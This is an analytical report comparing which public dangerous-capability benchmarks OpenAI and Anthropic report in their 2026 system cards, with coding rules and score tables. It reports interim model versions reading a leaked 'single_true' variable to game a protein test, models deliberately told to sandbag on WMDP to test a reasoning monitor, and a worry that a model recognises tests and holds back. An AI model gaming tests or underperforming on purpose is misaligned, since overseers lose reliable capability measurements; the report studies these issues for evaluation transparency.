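# Which public dangerous-capability tests each frontier AI developer reports and which it omits

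## The public tests and how their reporting is recorded

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Developers also use the names model card, safety report and preparedness report, but "system card" refers to all of them here. Many system cards have a section on dangerous-capability tests, which measure a model's ability to do things that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone grow a virus, breaking into computers, or carrying out AI research on its own. These tests are separate from tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model may be able to write an attack on a web browser and still refuse every request to do so.

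OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish model cards for their frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Some of the tests in those cards are public, so any of the five companies could run them and a reader could compare the results. But each company reports a different selection of tests and changes it from one model to the next. Recording which tests each company reports therefore requires a fixed list of tests and fixed rules for reading the cards.

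### How a score leads to a decision

Developers run these tests partly because they have promised to act on the results. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, including these five. All five policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

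The dangers that the policies most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the tests below fall into the same three groups. However, Meta's policy, as METR summarised it, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so Meta had no AI research threshold to test against.

Companies define their thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology when it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. No exam measures that directly, so developers test for something narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the industry's safety body, describes three methods. A developer can compare the new model with an older one it already judged safe, test for a "bottleneck" skill whose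 absence would stop an attacker, or have people rehearse part of an attack with and without the model's help, which costs far more. Public tests are mostly used for the first two.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, applies the bottleneck method. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices lack laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore gave Astra four troubleshooting tests and set a bar for each based on the performance of human experts. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the bar at 31%, rounded from the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile. Astra cleared the bar on three of the four tests, but on one of them only after OpenAI counted refused questions as correct answers. This refusal-adjusted score is an upper bound on the model's ability, since it would have got some of those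 questions wrong. OpenAI then treated the model as High in biology as a precaution.

The bars are only indicative, and OpenAI also drew on outside testers, red-teaming (experts trying to misuse the model) and earlier laboratory studies. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that a poor result on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a strong result is highly ambiguous because question sets leave out most of the difficulties of real work.

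### Which tests get a column

The table of the five developers has a column for each test whose method has been published, that outsiders can run by download or on request, and that measures a skill in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, or autonomous work and AI research. The last condition excludes tests of general knowledge and ordinary programming, such as GPQA and SWE-bench, although the Frontier Model Forum lists both among the benchmarks that developers use in these assessments.

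The second condition rules out in-house tests, which only the developer or its contractor can run. Examples are TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from unpublished laboratory protocols, and FrontierCyber, which the security firm Irregular runs under contract. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in real software in this test. Nobody else can check the scores on in-house tests or run a rival's model on the same questions, though these tests may well be more informative than the public ones. Ho and Berg found that, outside the public benchmarks, one company's results on another company's test were rarely known.

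Sixteen tests qualify: four in biology and chemistry, seven in cyber and five in autonomy and AI research.

**Biology and chemistry.** The nonprofit SecureBio published its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. By SecureBio's count, the test has 322 questions on practical virology, many about failed experiments and some with an image. For each question, the model sees four to ten statements and gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. VCT meets the rule because it is shared. TakeoverBench's score-tracking page, *Biological weapons development*, quotes a statement in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that smaller developers have it too.

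ProtocolQA is one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks that the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse released in 2024. Each question contains a published laboratory protocol with an added error and a description of the bad result, and the model must choose the right correction from several options. OpenAI uses 108 of these questions. Outsiders also run the test freely. For example, *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) compares eight systems on it and nine on the newer ProtocolQA2. Ho and Berg think ProtocolQA is a weaker guide to danger than VCT because its errors are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

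The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which the Center for AI Safety and partners released in 2024, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, plus a cybersecurity section that the table omits. It was designed partly for research on making models "unlearn" such knowledge, and Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. BioLP-bench, by Igor Ivanov (2024), is closer to ProtocolQA. The model reads a laboratory protocol containing harmless changes and one mistake that would ruin the experiment, and must identify the mistake in its own words. Both datasets are free to download.

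**Cyber.** This group is the largest because its tests have been replaced fastest; four of the seven appeared between May and August 2026. The oldest, *Cybench* (2024), from researchers at Stanford, uses 40 professional-level tasks from four capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack a deliberately weak program to recover a hidden string. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois, uses real web applications with 40 known critical-severity vulnerabilities. The model must carry out one of eight kinds of attack on them, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. Both sets of tasks are openly available.

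*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The model gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Illinois, sets a similar task in much larger programs, using 344 vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. A language model judges whether the input triggers the flaw in question. The SEC-bench Pro repository is public.

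Two tests from May 2026 measure whether a model can go beyond crashing a program and take control of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers a known flaw, which the model must turn into an exploit that runs code without permission. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among its authors, though the university researchers designed the benchmark. OpenAI has run the official version itself. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws, all in V8, and grades progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line of code to full control. A model that gets halfway earns half the marks, whereas it would earn none in ExploitGym. The code and test environments for ExploitBench are open source.

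SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 programs written from scratch and compiled into 262 variants with six tasks each. SRE-Bench is a borderline case because the team, led from Columbia University, does not release the programs. A model that had seen them in training could recognise them instead of analysing them. The team offers to run the test for any researcher who asks and to report the result. That satisfies "on request", so SRE-Bench gets a column, but outsiders have to trust the team's run.

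**Autonomy and AI research.** In OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024), the model must design, train and submit a working solution to each of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. METR's RE-Bench (November 2024) has seven open-ended problems in research engineering, such as making training code run faster, and METR compares the results with those of human experts who had eight hours. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), the model must reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself. Academic researchers in Tübingen first released PostTrainBench in late 2025. It gives the model ten hours and one graphics processor to take a small language model that has had only its basic training and train it further to do better on a chosen benchmark. The code for all four tests is public.

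METR's time horizon (2025) is the estimated length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long human experts take on a range of mostly software tasks (170 in the first version). It is the second borderline case because METR publishes the method and some of the tasks but holds others back, so a developer cannot fully reproduce the number. The table still includes it because METR belongs to none of the five companies and has measured models from several of them. A time horizon reported in a card will usually be METR's own figure.

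### Seven codes for a cell

Each cell of the table is one public test for one model.

| Mark | Code | When a cell gets it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reported | The developer prints its own score in the card, on the test as its builder published it |
| A | Reported in altered form | The developer ran the test after changing its questions, task set, time limit or grading |
| L | On the launch page only | The score is in the product announcement and missing from the card |
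| O | Run by an outside tester and quoted in the card | The developer prints someone else's score and none of its own |
| T | Announced retirement | The developer stops reporting the test and gives its reason in the card |
| D | Silent drop | The developer reported the test for the previous model and leaves it out without a word |
| N | Never reported | The developer has given no score for this model or any earlier one |

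A cell is blank if the test did not exist when the developer published the card. Without this rule, every card from 2025 would seem to omit SRE-Bench. When two codes fit a cell, the developer's own score in the card takes priority, followed by an outside tester's score in the card, then the launch page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, but the cell is coded R because the card has the same score. If a developer reports a final score for a test while announcing the test's retirement, the T code starts with the next model.

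Outside testers also publish their own results. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Astra's predecessor a score of about 54% on VCT. The table records what developers chose to disclose, so it includes such a figure only if the developer quotes it in the card.

The line between R and A needs the most care. Builders revise their own tests, so running an official version doesn't count as an alteration, though the entry should name the version. CVE-Bench has had at least three versions. *CyberEvolver* (2026) explains that version 2.0 repaired faults in the original grading and that version 2.1.0 replaced one of the eight attacks. It also lists a published run on only 34 of the 40 tasks, which is an A. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used an official update with 869 tasks, down from 898, which alone would leave the cell at R. But OpenAI also removed the two-hour limit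 per attempt used for the benchmark's main results and capped the length of the model's output instead, so the cell is an A.

The same card clearly shows other alterations. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open ones, which makes them harder, and set a new human baseline with 19 scientists. Its "MLE-Bench Revised" has 72 problems and replaces the easier old competitions with newer ones. "PostTrainBench Lite" covers 12 combinations of model and benchmark and allows five hours instead of ten. For SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI ran the May 2026 version, with 183 vulnerabilities, and added its own grading step after finding the public grader unreliable. Some of these changes probably improve the test. An A means only that the score cannot be compared with another company's score on the original.

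An R is not a mark of quality either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports against STREAM, a list of 23 pieces of information a reader needs to interpret a result. OpenAI's report on o3 gave, at least in part, 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA. Settings can matter as much as the choice of test. Spence and colleagues report that, with its public safeguards on, Astra solved 82.3% of the SRE-Bench programs that yielded a gradable run. With safeguards off and four attempts at each program, it solved 99.2% of all the programs.

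A D means that the developer said nothing about the test, for whatever reason. One possible reason is selective reporting, or choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. Another is that the test had become saturated, with models scoring so near the top that it no longer distinguished between them.

### Names, purposes and dates

In the main biology part of the Astra card, OpenAI reports the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) under the heading "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", so a search for the test's usual name would miss it there. The 322 questions, their attribution to SecureBio, and the expert average of 22.1%, which Ho and Berg quote from the VCT paper, identify it as the same test. The cell is therefore an R. OpenAI uses the name VCT later, in a passage on outside testing, for SecureBio's own run of the test. The two runs treat refusals differently. OpenAI reports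 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct, while SecureBio excludes refused questions and reports 57.8%. A reader could mistake the two runs for different tests, or the gap between the figures for progress.

Test names therefore need to be matched by builder, number of questions and human baseline, though these sometimes disagree too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279 questions in the full VCT but uses only the 107 without images. SecureBio also has a VCT-v2, which has a separate score in the Astra card. The opposite mistake is to merge different tests because their names are similar. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a different benchmark from CyberGym, with 920 vulnerabilities and the added task of repairing them. *K-Bench* (2026) describes LABBench2 as a revision of LAB-Bench with free-response tasks, so scores on the two are not interchangeable.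 OpenAI's "ExploitBench - Internal Port" uses newer flaws that OpenAI collected itself, which makes it an in-house test. The "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes in the Astra card is unrelated to METR's figure. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which measured how hard a mathematics problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

WMDP is the other hard case. The biological section of the Astra card omits it, but a section on monitoring reports a WMDP accuracy. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on 400 WMDP questions and checked whether a second system would detect this from the model's written reasoning. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

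OpenAI's score of 84.8% does not change the WMDP cell, but a note beside the cell records the number and its purpose. OpenAI wanted a baseline from which to measure a drop. It gives a single pair of figures for two models, does not break the 400 questions down by subject, and does not tie the result to a threshold in biology. The score arguably shows roughly what these models know, but coding it as reported would credit OpenAI with a biological assessment that it did not make. The note is included because ignoring the score would hide a published result.

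Cards also change after release. OpenAI amended the Astra card three times in September 2026. On the 9th, it rewrote passages on alignment and removed a chart. On the 22nd, it corrected scores on a health benchmark that a faulty configuration had distorted, and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the 29th, it added an appendix on its "dots" agents. The change log mentions no dangerous-capability score, but similar amendments could add a missing score or change a reported one. Each entry therefore gives the date of the card version it describes, which for Astra is 29 September 2026.

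OpenAI warns that the comparison figures it prints for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from what it published at launch. It also changed its ExploitBench scoring slightly between the GPT-5.6 Sol card and the Astra card. This report therefore takes each model's score from that model's own card, even when a newer card repeats it.

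## OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's two main cards from the summer of 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each include scores on eight of the public tests in the table, five of them in altered form. Between the two cards, OpenAI retired one public test, CVE-Bench, and gave a reason. OpenAI's earlier reporting was less consistent. PaperBench, which OpenAI built, was in the cards of late 2025 but was missing by July 2026, apparently without explanation. OpenAI also released one model in 2025 without a card.

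### Late and missing cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 is not in the table because none of the seven codes fits a model without a card. Two months before that release, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the system card for deep research about three weeks after the launch.

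OpenAI's timing has since improved. It published the Astra card on the day it began releasing the model, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day of that model's public release. GPT-5.6 had two cards. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when OpenAI, at the US government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. OpenAI also publishes documents for smaller releases, such as the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra.

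OpenAI's system cards do not always cover the "Pro" versions of its models. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no card of its own. The GPT-5.6 card provides limited evidence of how much such omissions matter, because it includes two in-house biology scores for GPT-5.5 Pro. That model scored 16.5% on a DNA design test, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 0.0% on a protein test, compared with 0.4%. These differences are small, but two scores are weak justification for leaving a version out.

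### What disappeared before GPT-5.6

OpenAI's system cards have been most consistent in their reporting on biology. OpenAI reported ProtocolQA for o3 in 2025 and was still reporting it in October 2026, in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, which covers a model for the life sciences. One reason may be that the biology rating has hardly changed. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High for biology in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, so for more than a year these tests have mostly confirmed a decision it had already made.

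The tests of AI research have changed much more. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published for GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, lists four of them: MLE-bench, PaperBench, and two in-house tests called OpenAI PRs and OPQA. OpenAI listed the same four for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming. According to the headings in the Codex card, OpenAI ran 30 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions and 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers, so both cells are an A. The headings in the GPT-5.2 card give no sizes, but OpenAI probably used the same subsets.

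The GPT-5.6 card, seven months later, has a new set of five tests for AI research. OpenAI said it wanted realistic, end-to-end tasks and described limitations of two older tests: Monorepo-Bench, an in-house programming test, was "becoming saturated", and OPQA contained some problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. The new set also omits PaperBench, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention.

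PaperBench's cell for GPT-5.6 is therefore provisionally a D. If OpenAI gave a reason in the card for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, the drop would count as an announced retirement. OpenAI may well have dropped the test for practical reasons, because reproducing a research paper takes a model far longer than answering a question, and it had already halved the set of papers in 2025. But OpenAI doesn't explain the drop in the GPT-5.6 card, though it does explain exactly what was wrong with OPQA, a test nobody outside OpenAI can run.

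The original MLE-bench is also missing from the GPT-5.6 card, but OpenAI replaced it with MLE-Bench Revised and explained that it was swapping out "saturated or low-signal tasks", so the table marks it A. The table excludes SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary programming repairs that OpenAI used in earlier cards. By GPT-5.2, OpenAI no longer included it among its tests of AI research, but still included OpenAI PRs, which outsiders cannot run, unlike SWE-bench Verified.

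One early reader noticed that the AI research section of the GPT-5.5 card seemed to repeat the text of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, including the older model's name, which raises a question about how carefully OpenAI prepared it. By that reader's account, GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor on one of four tests, did worse on another and roughly tied on two. OpenAI then replaced these tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that on the new ones the model improved "meaningfully" at debugging experiments and "substantially" at training a small language model. The new tests show faster progress, so OpenAI probably didn't switch to them to hide dangerous capabilities, though it may have had a commercial reason to.

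OpenAI's in-house cyber test, Cyber Range, appeared in the system cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI still listed it for GPT-5.5 Instant. The cyber section of the GPT-5.6 card omits it without explanation.

### Biology in the Astra card

For biology, the Astra and GPT-5.6 cards report the same four tests at the High level: VCT, the altered ProtocolQA and two in-house tests. But refusals make the two models' results harder to compare.

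| Test | Bar | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.5% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench (in-house) | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
| Tacit knowledge (in-house) | 80% | below 84.1% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

(For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI's text gives only the best refusal-adjusted score in the GPT-5.6 family, 84.1%, which belongs to the smaller Terra model.)

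On ProtocolQA, Astra scores either two points below Sol or two points above, depending on how one treats about four refused questions out of 108. Whether Astra passes the threshold on the tacit knowledge test also depends on how one treats refusals. Its two scores on that 60-question test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI writes that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in score mostly to safety training. The adjusted figures are therefore weak evidence of whether Astra knows more than Sol.

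The VCT question count also changed, from 350 in the GPT-5.6 card to 322 in the Astra card. SecureBio's own count is 322. Both cards give the same expert average, and the Astra change log does not mention the new question count. OpenAI may have run an earlier version of SecureBio's set on Sol or carried over an old number. Neither would count as an alteration by OpenAI, so both cells are marked R, with a note.

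OpenAI is considering retiring both in-house tests because it thinks they may be saturated. That is an odd word for TroubleshootingBench, since Astra answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The GPT-5.6 card explains the reasoning more clearly. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI suggested that the difference was noise on a test that had stopped measuring progress. So OpenAI calls a test saturated when scores level off, even well below the maximum. VCT might also qualify by that standard, since its unadjusted score changed little from Sol to Astra, but OpenAI has not proposed retiring it.

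If OpenAI drops both in-house tests, only the two public ones will remain at the High level. It may already have dropped one. The contents list of the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum, published eight weeks after the Astra card, still includes TroubleshootingBench but no tacit knowledge test. It also includes "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", which looks like yet another name for VCT.

The Astra card reports none of the sixteen public tests at the Critical level, which covers whether a model could help an expert design a new threat. OpenAI had used three other tests at this level but retired two of them, and the card includes Astra's results on those two for the last time.

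In the protein test, the model sees five designed proteins, only one of which binds to its target, and must find the binder without being told how many there are. Astra scored 0.0%, down from 7.6% for Sol and below the 30% threshold. OpenAI found in transcripts that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. This leak is a good reason to drop the test, but it does not explain the zero, since a model that knows there is one binder can guess correctly a fifth of the time. Astra's score may reflect how it answered as much as what it understands about proteins.

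In the DNA test, the model designs sequences meant to bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. OpenAI compared the designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and set the threshold at a 90% win rate. Astra won 11.27% of comparisons, and Sol had won 13.7%. OpenAI criticizes the test because another computer model, BPNet, scores the designs. A language model could therefore do well by reproducing BPNet's mistakes, and the result wouldn't show whether the DNA works in a laboratory.

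Both results were far below the bar, so retiring the tests does not hide an alarming score. OpenAI says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra. It kept the third test, which covers the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy and was developed by an outside company, Dyno Therapeutics. It also added three tests in which the model predicts how mutations affect a human protein, how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. Astra missed the bar on all four tests, though it came fairly close on the virus shells (0.528 against 0.600). OpenAI calls the bars for the new tests preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

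The three new tests use unpublished laboratory data, so a model cannot recall the answers, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can check the scores. The same trade-off arises in cybersecurity testing.

### Cyber in the Astra card

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cyber. For that assessment OpenAI "adopted four public benchmarks": ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench. Only SRE-Bench was new to the cards; the GPT-5.6 card had included the other three two months earlier as "Informational", OpenAI's label for tests with no capability threshold. In September they replaced CVE-Bench and an internal capture-the-flag set, which OpenAI had used to assess the High level and retired as saturated.

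The evidence of saturation is strong for the capture-the-flag set. OpenAI had chosen its 63 challenges because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, and Sol solved 96.7%. For CVE-Bench, the GPT-5.6 card shows the scores only in a chart and states that the new models did slightly better than earlier ones. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the test onto its own systems. It gave the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. It published no CVE-Bench score for Astra, so readers cannot check the claim of saturation.

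OpenAI changed how it ran the three surviving tests, and not in a consistent direction:

- ExploitBench moved closer to the official version. For Astra, OpenAI gives full marks for any flaw on which the model achieves full control, as the builders intended. Its scoring for Sol differed slightly, so Sol's cell is an A and Astra's an R.
- ExploitGym moved away. OpenAI reported Sol's results under the official two-hour limit as well as a six-hour one, then dropped the limit for Astra.
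- SEC-bench Pro also moved away. OpenAI used the public grader for Sol. For Astra, it had a second AI agent check whether each crash really came from the flaw in question, and it told the builders about the problem so that they could adopt the fix.

The new SEC-bench Pro grading is probably more accurate, but on two of the three tests, Astra's results are harder to compare with another company's than Sol's were.

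Astra scored 100% on the public test ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI advertised the score on the launch page but warns in the system card that it may be inflated, because the test uses old flaws that were probably described in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but took control of the program using a different flaw that it recalled from the following year. OpenAI then built an in-house version with 20 newer flaws, on which Astra also used two flaws that nobody had known about. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version, so its lead does not depend on recalling the old flaws.

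On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the programs within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. The next model has almost no room to improve on SRE-Bench or ExploitBench, two of the four adopted tests. OpenAI could retire both within a release or two, for the same reason it dropped CVE-Bench.

None of the four could have determined whether a model is Critical anyway. A Critical model must find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish. The model starts with a known flaw in ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and has to rediscover one in SEC-bench Pro.

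OpenAI's own experts ran the exercise that most closely matched the definition. They gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, along with up to 64 helper agents, and stepped in only for safety and to check results. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke into the kernel in no more than 12 hours. In separate tests, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

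For Sol, OpenAI had relied on a similar in-house exercise called VulnLMP. Sol found promising flaws in widely used software but never completed an attack, and OpenAI treated that failure as evidence against a Critical rating. In both cards, the cyber evidence closest to the threshold came from work that outsiders can't repeat. The public tests are more useful for comparing Astra with other models.

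### AI research in the Astra card

For Astra, OpenAI kept the five AI research tests from the GPT-5.6 card. Two of them, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised, are altered versions of public tests. OpenAI reports their scores only in charts, and the accompanying text describes the tests but doesn't discuss Astra's results.

OpenAI changed more than the number of tasks and the time allowed. PostTrainBench Lite scores the model from 0, if the small model it trains does not improve, to 1, if the small model matches the version that its own developer trained to follow instructions. In MLE-Bench Revised, the model can submit up to three solutions to a leaderboard and learn from the results. OpenAI then ranks the model's final solution against strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power. Another company would need those same solutions to reproduce the ranking.

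Again, OpenAI says the most about an in-house result. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05%). OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold for High but does not state the threshold in the text. Eleven weeks later, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in this category, so readers have good reason to want the threshold.

### The reasons OpenAI gives

Across the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI explained why it dropped or replaced eight dangerous-capability tests or sets of tests, not counting its revision of MLE-bench.

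| Test | Type | Card with the announcement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older capture-the-flag set | In-house | GPT-5.6 | Most challenges saturated |
| Monorepo-Bench | In-house | GPT-5.6 | Becoming saturated |
| OPQA | In-house | GPT-5.6 | Some problems unsolvable under test conditions |
| Newer capture-the-flag set | In-house | Astra | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | Public | Astra | Saturated |
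| VulnLMP | In-house | Astra | Other benchmarks and expert-led tests replace it |
| Protein binding | In-house | Astra | A variable name gave away part of the answer |
| DNA design | In-house | Astra | A computer model, not a laboratory, judges the designs |

OpenAI's reasons are specific, and some are embarrassing to the company, which makes them more believable. The biology tests are the best examples, because OpenAI published the new model's scores alongside its reasons. I expect this would take little effort for most tests, but OpenAI did not do it for CVE-Bench or the capture-the-flag set.

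OpenAI sometimes runs a test again after retiring it. The Astra card describes an experiment in which OpenAI told models to deliberately do badly on Monorepo-Bench, a retired test, and on the WMDP questions.

### OpenAI's entries in the table

The entries below use the GPT-5.6 card of 9 July 2026 and the Astra card as amended on 29 September 2026. A dash means the capabilities section omits the test without comment. Earlier cards and the launch pages determine whether the omission is an N, a D or an L.

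| Public test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | R: 55.5% | R: 55.78% | 350 questions, then 322 |
| ProtocolQA | A: 43.5% | A: 41.36% | Open-ended questions |
| WMDP | – | – | 84.8% in the Astra card's monitoring section |
| BioLP-bench | – | – | |
| Cybench | – | – | OpenAI used its own capture-the-flag sets |
| CVE-Bench | A: chart | T | 34 of 40 tasks for Sol |
| CyberGym | – | – | |
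| SEC-bench Pro | R: chart | A: chart | OpenAI's own grading step for Astra |
| ExploitGym | R: chart | A: chart | No time limit for Astra |
| ExploitBench | A: chart | R: 100% | Scoring now closer to the official version |
| SRE-Bench | (blank) | R: 99.2% | Best of four attempts |
| MLE-bench | A: chart | A: chart | MLE-Bench Revised, 72 problems |
| RE-Bench | – | – | |
| PaperBench | D, provisional | still missing | A for GPT-5.2-Codex, on 10 papers |
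| PostTrainBench | A: chart | A: chart | Lite version |
| METR's time horizon | – | – | |

OpenAI dropped none of these sixteen tests without explanation between the Sol and Astra cards. PaperBench is the only test on the list that it dropped for no known reason, and it did so before both cards.

### GPT-6.2

In the GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI regrouped the tests in each of the three areas by their role in the decision. Biology has one group for the High level and another for Critical, cyber has a group for Critical, and AI research has one for High. Each area also has a group called "Additional informational assessments". In the GPT-5.6 card, only cyber had an informational group, and three of the tests in that group became main evidence one model later. So an informational test may be one that OpenAI is trying out, not necessarily one that it is phasing out.

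Several of the additions are biology tests that are not public. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three that were new to him. In Bio-Probe, the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls both tests internal and exploratory. The third, from the outside group Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. OpenAI has not set a threshold for it.

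OpenAI evidently kept at least some of its High-level biology tests, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that scores on them had fallen slightly since Astra. In SecureBio's own run of VCT, however, the newer model scored about 61%, roughly three points above Astra. Mowshowitz worries that the model might be recognising tests and holding back. Refusals could also lower OpenAI's scores, as they did for Astra on ProtocolQA, whereas SecureBio excludes refused questions from its score.

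The new grouping matters most in AI research, because GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold there. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. If PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised are in the group that OpenAI used for that rating, then altered versions of public tests helped to trigger new safeguards. If they are in the informational group, the rating came from other evidence. The group headings do not show which group these two tests are in, or where the four public cyber tests went, so the GPT-6.2 cells are still unfilled. Each cell will need to give the test's group as well as a code, because an R does not show whether the score affected OpenAI's decision.

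## Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and includes scores on three of the sixteen public tests: VCT, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI's Astra card, published two days later, includes scores on eight. But Anthropic ran its three tests much as their builders designed them, while OpenAI altered five of its eight.

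Anthropic bases most of its risk assessment on tests it built or commissioned, experts' attempts to misuse the model, and its staff's experience working with it. Some of the reasons it gives for this are good, but outsiders can check very little of the evidence behind its main decisions.

### Which models the cards cover

Opus is Anthropic's long-running line of large models. In April 2026 the company introduced a more capable class, starting with Mythos Preview. Since June it has released each new model in this class in two forms that share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is the public form, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

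Anthropic reports no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's safeguards send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's cyber scores are for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, and the table lists that model instead of Fable.

Anthropic doesn't run every kind of test on every model. For models that do not push the frontier, it may skip expensive tests such as uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, describes the model as not advancing the company's capability frontier. A result missing from an Opus card may therefore reflect this policy, whether or not Anthropic doubted the test.

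### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it significantly helps people who have basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

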